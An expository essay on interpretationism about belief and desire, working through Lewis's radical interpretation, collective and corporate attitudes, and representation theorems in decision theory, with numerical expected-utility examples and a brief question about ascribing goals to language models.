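# Interpretationism about belief and desire, from persons to collectives and artificial agents

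## The question and the ideas it needs

Interpretationism is a view in the philosophy of mind about what it takes for something to have beliefs and desires. People ascribe both freely. Someone says that Blanca wants coffee. A business reporter writes that Starbucks wants to move in on the third-wave coffee market. A programmer, watching a language model rerun a failing test for the fourth time, says that it wants to finish the task. Each sentence helps a listener predict what will happen next, but it is much less clear what would make each sentence true.

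The obvious answer for Blanca points to her brain. Starbucks has no brain, though its employees do, and a language model is a computer program. One could reply that only the first sentence is literally true and that the other two are figures of speech. *Collective Intentionality*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calls this reply instrumentalism when it is applied to groups. On this view, "the Federal Reserve believes that interest rates ought to remain low" is a useful fiction. The entry gives two reasons to doubt this. Courts hold tobacco companies responsible for what they meant to do, and nobody thinks the responsibility is metaphorical. Such ascriptions also predict and explain what organisations do. Neither reason is conclusive, since a legal practice could rest on a mistake and false theories sometimes predict well. But they make the literal reading worth testing, and the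 second applies about as well to a language model as to a bank.

The question is what makes it true that Blanca or Starbucks wants a particular thing, not how anyone finds out. The American philosopher David Lewis raised this question in *Radical Interpretation* (1974), using an imaginary man named Karl. Given all the physical facts about Karl, what determines his beliefs and desires? In Lewis's words, "how do the facts determine these facts?"

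### Beliefs and desires as states with content

A belief is a belief that something is the case, and a desire is a desire for something to be the case. Intentionality is this property of being about something, and the content of a state is what it represents. Content need not match the world. For example, Blanca can believe that there is coffee in the kitchen when there is none. In everyday use, "intentional" means "done on purpose". In *Hybrid collective intentionality*, which extends interpretationism from persons to collectives, Brouwer, Ferrario and Porello (2020) warn against confusing the two senses. A belief is intentional in the first sense even though nobody forms it on purpose.

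Belief and desire both come in degrees. A credence is a degree of belief, a number from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). A utility is a number that represents how much someone wants an outcome. Its zero and unit are arbitrary, much like those of a temperature scale. The expected utility of an option is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the credence that the outcome will follow.

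Suppose Blanca has a credence of 0.6 that the café on the corner is open. For her, having coffee there has a utility of 10, walking there to find it closed has a utility of −5, and staying in with tea has a utility of 3.

- Walking to the café: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−5) = 4
- Staying in: 3

If she maximises expected utility, she walks. If her credence were 0.5, the walk would be worth only 2.5, and she would stay in. She would also stay in if her credence remained at 0.6 but her utility for tea rose to 5. Doubling every utility would change none of these choices, so the unit does not matter. Blanca does not have to do any arithmetic. The numbers describe how strongly she believes and wants things, and how her beliefs and desires combine when she acts.

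The example also shows why one cannot infer a belief from behaviour alone. Someone who sees Blanca stay at home could explain it by a doubt about the café or by a fondness for tea. Logical behaviourists, who held that a statement about a mental state means the same as a statement about dispositions to behave, ran into this problem in the mid-twentieth century. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) gives the example of Gene, who believes that it is going to rain and leaves his umbrella at home because he enjoys singing in the rain. What his belief leads him to do depends on what he wants. Any account of what makes ascriptions true must therefore explain beliefs and desires together.

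### Function, supervenience and grounding

Functionalists concluded that a state counts as a desire because of the role it plays alongside other states, not because of what it is made of. A functionalist might say that Blanca wants some coffee if she is in a state that disposes her to order coffee when someone offers it, provided she has no stronger desire to avoid it. States made of different materials can play the same role in different systems (philosophers call this multiple realisation), so the sentences about Starbucks and the language model are not false merely because neither has a brain.

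One set of facts supervenes on another if the first cannot differ without a difference in the second. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, two tables cannot differ in solidity without differing in their atomic structure. Sometimes the second set must include facts about more than the object itself. An exact counterfeit of a dollar bill is still a counterfeit, because being a dollar depends on who printed it and where. Lewis assumed that the mind supervenes on the physical when he ruled out two Karls who are exactly alike physically but differ in what they believe or desire.

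Supervenience, however, is only a pattern of variation, and it can run both ways. Two circles cannot differ in area without differing in radius, or in radius without differing in area, but area and radius cannot each explain the other. Philosophers now tend to use grounding instead, which runs only one way. Physical states ground Blanca's desire if they constitute it, so that she has the desire in virtue of them.

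Saying that some lower-level facts ground the attitudes of a person or a company does not explain why those facts yield these attitudes and not others. Brouwer and colleagues remark that "functions are cheap", meaning that one can pair physical facts with attitudes in endlessly many ways. A theory has to explain what is special about the right pairing.

### The interpretationist answer

An interpretation is a complete assignment of beliefs and desires to a system. Most possible interpretations are hopeless, such as one that explains Blanca's walk to the café by a desire to be run over and a belief that the traffic is heaviest on the corner. Interpretationists hold that the correct interpretation is the best one, and that the system really has the beliefs and desires it assigns. The best interpretation is, above all, one that makes the system's actions reasonable given its evidence. In *The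 Metaphysics of Representation* (2021), a summary of his 2020 book of the same name, the philosopher J. Robert G. Williams states the hypothesis that the correct interpretation of an agent's inner states is the one that makes the agent most rational. The hypothesis needs this standard to be strict enough to exclude the hopeless interpretations. In "The Nature of Representation", a 2015 interview on the blog *Imperfect Cognitions*, Williams traced his interest in the subject to arguments that "wild and crazy" interpretations can rationalise a person's actions as well as sensible ones can.

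Interpretationists usually present the idea through an ideal interpreter, an imagined reasoner with unlimited powers who knows every relevant fact except the attitudes in question. In Lewis's version of the task, as Elliott describes it in *Radical Misinterpretation*, the interpreter has no direct access to the mental life of Karl, the person being interpreted, to the meanings of his words or to any other intentional property.

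No such reasoner has to exist. Lewis called his "mighty knower" a way of dramatising the problem, harmless so long as one can take it or leave it. For Brouwer and colleagues, the interpreter stands for a function that takes lower-level facts about the world and returns attitudes. Similarly, an astronomer who says that a thermometer at the centre of the sun would read fifteen million degrees is describing the sun, not a thermometer. So a hermit whom nobody tries to understand still has beliefs, and a company does not acquire a goal just because reporters describe it as having one. Some in the wider tradition give the interpreter a more serious role. In *Interpretivism*, Byrne finds in the writings of Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson the bolder conjecture that there is no gap between our best judgements of a person's beliefs and desires and the truth about them.

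### Three kinds of collective attitude

A collective is any collection of entities of which at least some are agents. Talk of what a collective thinks can mean several things, and we need to know which is meant before we can interpret a company. The philosopher Christian List's *Three kinds of collective attitudes* distinguishes aggregate, common and corporate attitudes.

An aggregate attitude is a summary of the members' attitudes under some rule, such as majority or average. List's example is the claim that the current generation of teenagers likes Facebook. A different rule may give a different answer. Members' attitudes can also be summarised through their behaviour. In the Iowa Presidential Election Market, traders could buy a bet that paid one dollar if the Democratic candidate won. A trader who cares only about expected winnings, and whose credence in that victory is 0.6, will pay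 up to 60 cents for the bet. List therefore treats the market price as the market's aggregate credence, although the traders need not think of themselves as a group.

An attitude is common in a group when every member holds it, every member believes that every other member holds it, every member believes that every other member believes this, and so on. Money depends on common attitudes, since a currency usually loses its value once people no longer commonly believe that it has any.

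A corporate attitude belongs to the collective as an agent in its own right. List's candidates for such agents include the United States Supreme Court, commercial corporations and states, but not the people who happen to be on Times Square at a given moment. A collective can hold a corporate attitude without holding either of the other kinds. For example, a state can act, through its intelligence services, on beliefs about matters that most of its citizens have never thought about.

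A case in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, similar to one by Margaret Gilbert, a philosopher of social groups, illustrates the difference between common and corporate attitudes. A company sets up one committee on its dress code and another on its new phone system, and by coincidence appoints the same people to both. Every member thinks spandex is unsuitable for the office and knows that the others think so too. It seems right to say that the dress code committee believes spandex is inappropriate and that the phone committee does not, even though their members have the same beliefs, including about one another. The example is persuasive, probably because only the dress code committee would ever act on the belief, though Angelo Corlett has criticised examples of this sort.

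The question about Starbucks needs a new answer only for corporate attitudes. Aggregate and common attitudes are just patterns in what individuals believe and want, as Brouwer and colleagues point out. Once we have an account of Blanca's attitudes and everyone else's, we only need to pick a rule or spell out the pattern. With a corporate attitude, we still have to ask which facts make the ascription true, and whether facts about the members are enough.

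Joint intentions are another separate matter. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* (2013), you and I each plan to visit the Taj Mahal tomorrow. It does not follow that we intend to go together, and philosophers have written a great deal about what more a joint intention requires. They mostly ask how individuals' intentions fit together, a question that arises even for two people on an outing who do not form a further agent.

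### What counts as an agent

Brouwer and colleagues work with a deliberately undemanding notion of agency, which is used throughout. An agent is a system that responds more or less rationally to evidence, given what it desires. We must be able to ascribe states like belief and desire to it, however coarse and inflexible, and to see what it does as a choice from a set of options. There must also be some coherence between the states and the choices. The system need not be conscious, self-aware or free, or have any substantial autonomy. They suggest that readers who want to reserve the word "agent" for something more demanding can use another label for such systems.

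List has a similar definition, on which cats and chimpanzees are agents and a sufficiently sophisticated robot could in principle be one. He accepts that a thermostat may qualify too, with its one belief and one desire about the temperature. The definition loses little by including thermostats, because being an agent in this sense implies nothing about how anyone ought to treat a system, and the interesting differences between systems lie in how rich a set of attitudes they have. A language model that qualified would not, for that reason alone, be conscious or have any moral claims.

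Another worry is that the definition is circular, because corporate attitudes are defined as the attitudes of a group agent, and a group agent as a collective that has corporate attitudes. List responds with a functionalist account, in which a collective's beliefs are the states whose role is to represent its surroundings, and its desires are those whose role is to set targets for it to pursue. We can look for states with those roles without first deciding whether the collective is an agent.

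The condition "more or less rational" still rules out many systems. Nobody should ascribe goals to a stampede, since the way individuals react to one another explains it better. People ignore base rates and change their choices with the wording of a question, but List observes that these failures are local and that people still generally act on beliefs and desires. He adds that the burden of proof varies. What we know about humans in general creates a presumption that any given human is an agent, and only persistent, pervasive irrationality would overturn it. There is no such presumption for groups, so whoever claims that a group is an agent has to show it. List does not discuss language models, but there is no comparable presumption for them either, so the same burden seems to fall on anyone who takes the programmer's remark literally.

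## Lewis's method for finding a person's beliefs and desires

Later interpretationists, including Williams as well as Brouwer and colleagues, start from the method Lewis set out in 1974. He designed it for a human being with a language, so it covers more than beliefs and desires. He also revised it in important ways over the next twenty years, and some of the disagreement about interpretationism arises because readers have different versions in mind.

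### The problem about Karl

The interpreter starts with P, the whole truth about Karl as a physical system. P covers how he moves, what light and sound reach him, every particle in his body, and the history of all this. It also covers causes and counterfactuals, so it includes what Karl would do if something else happened to him. It even includes more abstract facts, such as the fact that Karl has some states or other that stand in a certain pattern of causal relations. The interpreter has to work out three things from P:

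- **Ao:** Karl's beliefs and desires, expressed in our language.
- **Ak:** Karl's beliefs and desires, expressed in Karl's language.
- **M:** the meanings of Karl's sentences, chiefly the conditions under which they are true, together with a grammar that generates them.

Ao and Ak describe the same attitudes, but they give the interpreter different information until he knows what Karl's sentences mean. Lewis's example is the Pig Latin sentence "ownsnay isyay itewhay". We might discover that Karl would use it to express something he believes, but not know that it has anything to do with snow. We might also discover that he believes snow is white, but not know how he would say so.

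P contains only physical facts, so the interpreter needs principles that connect those facts to attitudes. Lewis takes these principles from our general theory of persons, which is our common-sense understanding of how beliefs, desires and meanings normally relate to one another, to perception and to action. He thinks that this theory defines its own terms, so that something counts as a person's system of beliefs, desires and meanings if and only if it more or less fits the theory. It is a further, empirical claim that nearly every human being has such a system, but it is so well confirmed that we take it for granted. Because the concept of belief is shared by everyone, the theory that defines it must be too, so Lewis excludes specialist scientific findings from it.

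### The six principles

| Principle | What it connects | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Charity | Ao and P | Karl believes and desires what he ought to, given the life he has had |
| Rationalization | Ao and P | Karl's beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does |
| Truthfulness | Ao and M | Karl's attitudes about speech fit a convention of speaking truthfully |
| Generativity | M alone | A finite and fairly simple set of rules yields the meanings of his sentences |
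| Manifestation | P and Ak, and to a slight extent Ao | The sentences Karl is disposed to utter normally express what he believes |
| Triangle | Ao, M and Ak | Karl has the same beliefs and desires whichever language expresses them |

Charity depends on a standard of what Karl ought to believe, and Lewis says that the standard has to be ours because we have no other. He prefers a version of charity on which Karl shares our methods, because giving Karl our own beliefs and desires wherever the other principles allow would be unfair to someone who has had different evidence. A single inductive method should lead to roughly our beliefs from our evidence and roughly Karl's beliefs from his. A single set of basic values should also yield roughly our desires given our beliefs and roughly Karl's desires given his. If everyone Karl grew up with told him that whales are fish, the interpreter should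 conclude that he thinks whales are fish. "Roughly" allows for the effects of upbringing, since Karl may never have learned to distrust hasty generalisations, or may have learned to like raw eel.

The interpreter lists the things Karl might do at a given moment, exactly one of which he must do. According to Rationalization, the one he does should have the highest expected utility, or tie for the highest, by the credences and utilities in Ao. Behaviour here means bodily movement. P includes the paths along which Karl's fingers move, but not his signing a cheque, because that description already involves his intentions. Lewis regards decision theory, without its frills, as an orderly statement of platitudes about belief, desire and choice, and denies that it covertly introduces specialist science.

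Together, these two principles largely determine which beliefs and desires the interpreter assigns. Suppose that Karl stays at home with tea. The interpreter could explain this by giving him Blanca's utilities (10 for coffee at the café, −5 for finding it closed and 3 for tea) and a credence of 0.5 that the café is open. But suppose P also includes the facts that he passed the café a minute ago and that light from the open door and the crowded tables reached his eyes. Charity now requires the interpreter to fit his credence to this evidence, at about 0.95, which gives the walk an expected utility of 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−5) = 9.25. Given that credence, the interpreter can make sense of his staying in only by supposing either that tea is worth at least 9.25 to him or that he cares less about coffee than Blanca does.

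The other four principles concern language. Lewis illustrates Truthfulness with the word "Ionlay!", to which M assigns the condition that a lion is present. If M is right, Karl wants to say the word only when a lion is present, and believes that the people he talks to want the same. When he hears one of them say it, he comes to believe that a lion is present, and he believes that they respond in the same way. He also believes that they expect all this of him, or at least that they do not expect otherwise. Under Manifestation, Karl's utterances should match his beliefs unless Ao gives him a reason to lie or keep a secret. The six principles overlap, and Lewis allows that he may have missed some.

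### Attitudes before language

Davidson's work on interpretation grew out of a thought experiment by his teacher, W. V. O. Quine. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* describes a translator who meets a speaker of a completely unknown language and can rely only on what the speaker assents to and dissents from. The speaker says "Gavagai" when a rabbit runs past. "Rabbit" fits all his responses, but so does "undetached rabbit part", because wherever there is a rabbit there is also a part of one. Quine concluded that there is no fact about which translation is correct. Davidson instead asked the interpreter to construct a theory of meaning for the speaker's whole language.

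Lewis treats Davidson's problem as one part of his own. Given the beliefs that Karl expresses in his own language, what do his sentences mean, and what does he believe in our terms? Expanded to cover everything that Lewis wants to know, Davidson's procedure would go like this:

1. Fill in Ao provisionally, using Charity.
2. Use Karl's dispositions to speak to fill in the beliefs in Ak, setting aside cases in which Ao gives him a reason to deceive.
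3. Fill in M and revise the beliefs in Ao at the same time, balancing Charity against Generativity and keeping to the Triangle Principle.
4. Revise the desires in Ao to make sense of Karl's behaviour, and use M to express them in his language.
5. If the changes to Ao would have affected step 2, go back and repeat from there.

Lewis doubts that this is adequate. It makes no use of Truthfulness, and it uses Rationalization to constrain Karl's desires but not his beliefs. It treats what people say as the main evidence of what they believe, although what they do without speaking is evidence too. His own procedure runs almost the other way:

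1. Fill in Ao completely from Karl's behaviour and his history of evidence, using Rationalization and Charity. Speech counts simply as more behaviour.
2. Use Karl's attitudes about speech to fill in M, in accordance with Truthfulness and Generativity.
3. Derive Ak from Ao and M by the Triangle Principle. Manifestation should then hold automatically.

In this order, the interpreter works out beliefs and desires before asking what any sentence means, so a creature without a language can still have a full set of attitudes. But Lewis is not strongly committed to the order. If the steps could not be separated, the interpreter could try every combination of Ao, Ak and M and keep whichever fit the principles best. This would be hopeless in practice, but Lewis is concerned with which principles constrain the interpretation and how much they determine.

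Lewis accepts that his principles do not settle everything. Examples like Quine's persuade him that the truth conditions of whole sentences do not fully determine the meanings of individual words. He also accepts that when no solution fits every principle perfectly, several compromises may be equally good, and he suggests the confused desires of a compulsive thief as a possible example. But he does not accept that two solutions could fit all the principles perfectly and still differ about Karl's beliefs, his desires or the truth conditions of his sentences. If someone proved that they could, Lewis says, that would show that we had not yet found all the principles. He calls this a credo, and it seems to be no more than that. Two perfect solutions would not refute it, but Lewis would then have to supply the missing principle, and the credo gives no reason to think that one exists.

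### From Karl to Karl's kind

Lewis (1983) reprinted the article in *Philosophical Papers* with a postscript saying he had stated the problem in an "unduly individualistic" way. By then he thought we should interpret Karl's kind first and then Karl.

Lewis supports this with the example of a mass-produced calculator, the Texas Instruments 58C. When a 58C is in a certain hardware state, S, it has the number 6099241494 stored in register 17. We interpret S this way because of its causal role in how the 58C works. Suppose one machine has a manufacturing defect. It can still be in S, but there S has different causes and effects. If we studied that machine by itself, we would have no reason to connect S with that number. He thinks we would still say, rightly, that when the defective machine is in S it has 6099241494 in register 17, because that is what S is for any 58C.

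He thinks the same can happen with people. Karl might believe himself a fool and desire fame even though the best interpretation of Karl alone would assign him neither attitude, as long as he is in two states that are that belief and that desire in people generally. The revised method therefore has more steps:

1. Pick out the kind to which Karl belongs, such as human beings.
2. Consider schemes of interpretation for the kind. A scheme is a function that takes someone's total physical state at a moment and returns a set of attitudes and meanings.
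3. Find the scheme that conforms best to the principles overall, across the members of the kind at all times, including how they would have been in other circumstances.
4. Apply this scheme to Karl's present state.

Whatever the best scheme assigns is correct, even if Karl is one of the cases where it fits badly.

Lewis offers this as a compromise between two intuitions. One is that a mental state could occasionally fail to play its usual role, as S does in the defective calculator. The other is that Karl's beliefs should depend on how Karl is, not on what causes what in other people. The revised view allows exceptions, but only rare ones. If most 58Cs had the defect, the defective role would be the normal one. Karl's states are still states of Karl, although what makes one of them a desire for fame depends to a limited extent on other people.

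The method's weak point is the choice of kind, because Karl belongs to many kinds, some broader than others, and different choices may favour different schemes. Human brains might vary so much that the relevant kind contains only Karl and the ways he might have been, which would bring back the original individualistic question. Lewis says we should be prepared to accept such a narrow kind if the facts force us to, but should not adopt it on principle. The same problem could arise for a company whose organisation is unique.

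Two or more schemes may also tie for best, or beat all the rest without being comparable to each other. Where they conflict, Karl's attitudes are indeterminate. Lewis describes a cautious way of talking about them, which ascribes only what all the tied schemes agree on, and a more daring way, which ascribes everything that any of them assigns. Suppose two tied schemes both assign Karl a desire for fame, but one assigns him the belief that he is a fool and the other the belief that he is a genius. A cautious speaker can say that he desires fame but must leave the belief open. A daring speaker can say that he believes he is a fool and also that he believes he is a genius, but not that he believes he is both, since neither scheme assigns that belief. The daring way seems awkward for credences. If one scheme gives Karl a credence of 0.4 in rain and the other 0.7, a daring speaker would ascribe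 both credences to him, whereas a cautious speaker can still say that his credence is between 0.4 and 0.7.

### Behaviour and inner states

Many philosophers read Lewis as holding that Karl's beliefs and desires are just patterns in how he behaves in response to evidence. Elliott argues that this is a misreading, caused mostly by the 1974 article. He quotes a 1991 letter in which Lewis called the article "too behaviouristic".

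Lewis (1994) gives the clearest statement of the alternative in *Reduction of Mind*. He asks which beliefs and desires would best make sense of the behaviour that one of Karl's inner states typically causes, and says that the state is that system of beliefs and desires. A behaviourist would instead assign Karl the beliefs and desires that best make sense of what Karl himself is disposed to do. Lewis can therefore say that someone with total, incurable paralysis can have a rich mental life. Such a person has no dispositions to behave that we could interpret, but is in states that typically cause behaviour in other people.

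We name inner states by their causal roles. Suppose that common-sense psychology names just three mental states, L, M and N, and describes how they affect one another, what perceptible causes they have and what behaviour they produce. Then M is the second state in a trio that plays this whole role. This lets us define all three together without circularity. Which physical states play the role is an empirical matter. Lewis says that the definition alone would allow currents on a silicon chip or an enormous assembly of beer cans to play it, but that we know enough about people to conclude that in them some pattern of neural activity does.

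Elliott reconstructs the rest of the theory from Lewis's later papers and letters. We use contents to index inner states, much as we use numbers to index temperatures, because relations among the contents mirror relations among the states. We use principles of fit to judge how well an assignment of contents matches the causal roles, and principles of humanity to choose among assignments that fit equally well. The principles of humanity count against attitudes that would be unintelligible in someone who has lived the person's life, such as a basic craving for a saucer of mud. They also count against highly artificial contents, although Elliott thinks commentators have overemphasized this.

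A simplified principle of fit shows how much more than actual behaviour matters. Write C for a set of credences, U for a set of utilities, and C(·|e) for the credences that result from updating C on evidence e. A state has the content ⟨C, U⟩ only if, whenever evidence e takes people from that state into another:

- the new state has the content ⟨C(·|e), U⟩, and
- people in the new state act so as to maximise expected utility by C(·|e) and U.

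Suppose that Karl looks out of the window, sees lights on in the café and walks towards it. This fits both a desire for coffee and a desire for fresh air. But suppose he would have stayed at home if the café had been dark, which makes sense if he wants coffee but not if he wants fresh air. His actual state and the one he would have been in both come from the same earlier state by different evidence, so a single C and U must make sense of his behaviour in both. What Karl would have done therefore helps to determine what he wants, even if he never does it. Elliott mentions a fear of clowns, which Karl can have even if the circus never comes to town.

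Elliott uses this to criticise a comparison by the philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi, who treats the principles as voters. One voter ranks interpretations by how well Karl's beliefs fit his evidence, another by how well his attitudes fit his behaviour, and the correct interpretation is the best compromise. If each voter looks only at what has actually happened, no compromise between them can take account of what Karl would have done had he seen something else. Elliott thinks the comparison would be accurate if fit and humanity were the voters, with fit having priority.

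Elliott rejects two other common readings. One is that the correct interpretation makes Karl as rational as possible, which is close to the hypothesis Williams defends. Lewis wrote in 1994 that common-sense psychology is a theory of imperfect, near-enough rationality, since everyone knows that people overlook options and make bad inferences. An interpretation can therefore go wrong by making Karl too rational. The other reading, which Elliott finds in Williams and in Brouwer and colleagues, is that we must know Karl's evidence and options before we can begin to interpret him. On Elliott's account there is no such earlier stage, because experiences, beliefs, desires and intentions all help to define one another. For example, a state that round things typically cause is a good candidate for an experience of something round, but a worse one if it does not cause the beliefs that such an experience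 normally produces.

This is a convincing account of Lewis's considered view, because he is explicit about inner states and kinds in the texts of 1983 and 1994. It is less convincing for the 1974 article. There, P already contained Karl's inner states and their causal relations, but the first step of the method uses P only as a source of information about his behaviour and his evidence. Lewis later told readers to treat the article with caution, partly because it began as a conversation with Davidson. So people who build on the 1974 version are defending a real position, even if Lewis did not hold it for long. If behaviour and evidence are the only data, two systems that would respond alike to all possible evidence have the same attitudes, however they work inside, but their attitudes may differ if inner states and their roles are also data.

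### Whether content depends on the surroundings

In 1983 Lewis also explained that Ao should describe belief in a narrow psychological sense, as the belief that governs behaviour. In his example, Pierre has heard of London under the name "Londres" and thinks it is pretty, so we ordinarily say he believes London is pretty. If the city he had heard of under that name had been Bristol, and everything in his head had been the same, we would say he believed Bristol was pretty. Ao should be the same in both cases, and should describe him only as believing that the city he has heard of as "Londres" is pretty. Philosophers call this narrow content, as opposed to wide content, which depends on the things a person has been in contact with. Lewis later argued that a brain in a bottle, with the same brain states as yours but connected only to a virtual reality computer, must in some good sense believe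 what you believe.

In *Lewis on Intentionality*, Stalnaker (2004) doubts that Lewis's theory can provide narrow content, or needs to. One of his arguments is that, on this theory, the content of your states depends on what they typically do in members of your kind, and you may not be typical. Two people who are exactly alike inside could therefore differ in narrow content if they belonged to different kinds. Lewis had accepted this, and claimed only that duplicates of the same kind, living under the same laws of nature, have the same narrow content. Stalnaker replies that after this concession it is no longer clear why anyone would want narrow content. Lewis could say that the concession is small, because most people are typical of their kind, but he would still need to explain why what Pierre believes can depend on other people's brains but not on the city he has heard of.

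Stalnaker also sees a conflict between two parts of Lewis's work. When Lewis wrote about how a language gets its meaning, he held that the correct interpretation is the one that comes closest to making the speaker's whole theory true, as long as the predicates stand for reasonably natural properties. This condition rules out perverse interpretations, but it applies only if there are predicates to interpret. Lewis denied that common-sense psychology is committed to an inner language, and a pattern of dispositions has no predicates. Another problem is that each word gets its meaning from the whole theory, so if two people disagree about one thing, nearly all their words differ in meaning and they disagree about almost everything they can say. Stalnaker would rather let causal relations between thinkers and their surroundings help determine content, and give up the claim that content is narrow.

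The more Lewis's method relies on the limit on predicates, the more serious the conflict is. If Elliott is right, the limit was never essential. The principles of humanity also restrict which basic desires a person can have and which hypotheses she finds plausible before she has any evidence. Those restrictions apply to whole systems of belief and desire, so they do not require sentences in the head. But they would have to be strong, because behaviour alone does little to settle what a person believes and desires.

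## Why choices alone do not settle beliefs and desires

Suppose Blanca goes out without an umbrella. One interpreter gives her a credence of 0.25 in rain. Another gives her a credence of 0.5, halves her utilities for outcomes with rain, and multiplies her utilities for outcomes without rain by 1.5.

| Credence in rain | Option | Utility in rain | Utility in the dry | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
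| 0.25 | Take umbrella | 8 | 6 | 0.25 × 8 + 0.75 × 6 = 6.5 |
| 0.25 | Leave it | 0 | 10 | 0.25 × 0 + 0.75 × 10 = 7.5 |
| 0.5 | Take umbrella | 4 | 9 | 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 9 = 6.5 |
| 0.5 | Leave it | 0 | 15 | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 15 = 7.5 |

Both interpretations explain why she leaves the umbrella behind, and both assign each option the same value to her. But they differ on how likely she thinks rain is.

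One can do this with any credences and any number of options. Let p(s) be Blanca's credence in a state of the world s, and u(a, s) her utility for doing a in that state. Choose any other credences q, as long as q gives some credence to every state that p does, and define new utilities:

u′(a, s) = u(a, s) × p(s) / q(s)

Then q(s) × u′(a, s) = p(s) × u(a, s) in every state, so every option keeps its expected utility. Adding a raincoat or a taxi to the list of options would not help.

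Lewis's principle of fit also takes account of what Blanca would do if she saw something else, but that does not decide between the interpretations either. Suppose that, on both, she thinks a dark sky has a probability of 0.9 if it is going to rain and 0.3 if it is not. When she sees a dark sky, her credence in rain rises from 0.25 to 0.5 on the first interpretation and from 0.5 to 0.75 on the second. Taking the umbrella is now worth 7 against 5 for leaving it on the first, and 5.25 against 3.75 on the second, so she takes it on both. After she updates on any evidence e, each option's expected utility on the second interpretation is p(e)/q(e) times its expected utility on the first, where p and q are her prior credences on the first and second interpretations. Here the factor is 0.45/0.6, or three quarters. Because it is the same for every option, it does not change which one she chooses.

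The trick would fail if an outcome had to have the same utility whatever the state of the world. Suppose Blanca prefers £10 if it stays dry to £10 if it rains. If £10 is worth the same to her in both cases, she must think dry weather more likely, and more elaborate bets would show how much more likely. The interpreter who gives her a credence of 0.5 in rain has to suppose instead that money is worth more to her in dry weather, and three times as much if her other bets all fit a credence of 0.25 in rain. Decision theorists call the assumption that rules this out state-independence. It is often reasonable, but it could be false, since Blanca might value £10 more in the rain, when she needs a taxi. It is also an assumption about what she wants, so an interpreter who relies on it has not derived her desires from her choices alone.

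### What representation theorems prove

Decision theorists have nevertheless proved results that seem to show how to work back from choices to attitudes. A representation theorem starts with a person's preferences and a list of conditions on them, called axioms. For example, preferences must be transitive, so anyone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water must also prefer tea to water. If the preferences satisfy all the axioms, there is a credence function and a utility function such that the person prefers one thing to another exactly when its expected utility is higher. Some theorems also establish uniqueness, meaning that only one credence function will do and that the utilities are fixed except for the choice of unit and zero. Frank Ramsey and Leonard Savage both proved theorems of this kind.

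Such a theorem shows only that one can represent a person as having certain credences and utilities. Concluding that she has them requires a further philosophical claim. Interpretationists can make that claim, because they think that having an attitude consists in being correctly interpreted as having it.

The axioms also include assumptions about how many things a person has preferences between. Savage's theorem requires preferences between all possible functions from states to consequences. So for every consequence there must be an act, called a constant act, that produces it in every state. One of Blanca's constant acts would get her soaked by the rain even on a dry day. Savage also assumes state-independence, which lets him prove that the credences are unique.

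Richard Jeffrey's decision theory does not need impossible acts. In his theory, people have preferences between propositions, such as that it will rain. The utility of a proposition for a person is the average utility of the ways it could be true, weighted by the person's credence in each. Ethan Bolker proved its representation theorem, which impressed both Lewis and Davidson, but his axioms do not guarantee unique credences.

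### Hattiangadi and Stefánsson's trilemma

Hattiangadi and Stefánsson (2021), in *Radical interpretation and decision theory*, argue that an interpretationist cannot rely on any existing theorem of this kind. Each has at least one of three defects:

- **Underdetermination:** the same preferences fit credences that conflict.
- **Inapplicability:** the axioms are so demanding that no actual person comes close to satisfying them.
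- **Inaccessibility:** the theorem requires information about the person's mind that the interpreter cannot get from the physical facts.

They use Jeffrey's theory to illustrate underdetermination. Karla, their version of Karl, considers two propositions. X is that it will snow in London and she will have a successful career, and Y is that it will snow in Copenhagen and she will have a successful career. She may well think one of them likelier, but her preferences need not reveal which. Jeffrey gives the trivial proposition that something or other will happen a utility of 0. We can then choose a number c, multiply the credence of every proposition by (1 + c × its utility), and divide its utility by the same amount. This leaves all her preferences as they were. If X is the more desirable of the two, because Karla lives in London and likes snow, setting c to 0.5 could have this effect:

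| Proposition | Old credence | Old utility | New credence | New utility | Product, old and new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X (London) | 0.20 | 3 | 0.50 | 1.20 | 0.60 |
| Y (Copenhagen) | 0.25 | 1 | 0.375 | 0.67 | 0.25 |

On the old interpretation, Karla thinks Copenhagen is more likely, while on the new one she thinks London is. On Davidson's method, this problem would extend to language. Interpreters who disagree about Karla's credences can also disagree about which sentences she holds true, and therefore about which translation is most charitable.

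Hattiangadi and Stefánsson say that such a reversal is possible for any two logically independent propositions, provided that neither has a product close to zero. This is too strong, because if X and Y are equally desirable, as they may be if Karla does not care where it snows, the rule multiplies both credences by the same factor and their order stays the same. The value of c is also limited, because no credence can be negative. If there were no limit to how good or bad things could be for Karla, c would have to be 0 and her credences would be unique. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson mention unbounded desires as a way to avoid the underdetermination, but reply that people can have beliefs without them. These qualifications reduce the underdetermination, but a good deal remains.

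Elliott accepts that preferences do not fix credences and utilities, but denies that Lewis ever thought they did. Lewis could rely on Charity, or on his later principles of humanity, to fix the rest. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson reply that to apply Charity, an interpreter must already know the content of Karla's evidence and what she believed before she had any. The umbrella example supports part of this reply. On both interpretations, Blanca responds to the dark sky exactly as she should, so a rule for updating beliefs cannot separate them. A limit on the credences that a reasonable person starts with, or on what she could intelligibly want, could separate them. Lewis's theory includes limits of both kinds, although he only sketched them.

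The charge of inapplicability is mainly about constant acts, which have the same consequence in every state of the world. Haim Gaifman and Yang Liu have shown that Savage's approach needs only two of them, but Hattiangadi and Stefánsson think even two are too many. If Karla thinks a meteorite might soon wipe out humanity, a constant act would have to produce the same consequence whether or not that happened. If belief required preferences about such acts, it would be hard to see how anyone could have beliefs.

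But a theorem's axioms can be much more demanding than the theory behind it. Elliott points out that Bolker's theorem requires preferences over infinitely many propositions, whereas Jeffrey's decision theory does not. The axioms are sufficient for the representation but much stronger than necessary. So people who violate them may still have preferences that fit some credences and utilities, and those whose preferences fit only roughly may be rational enough for Lewis. This seems to answer the objection that people violate the axioms. But more interpretations satisfy the weaker conditions, so the interpretationist faces underdetermination again.

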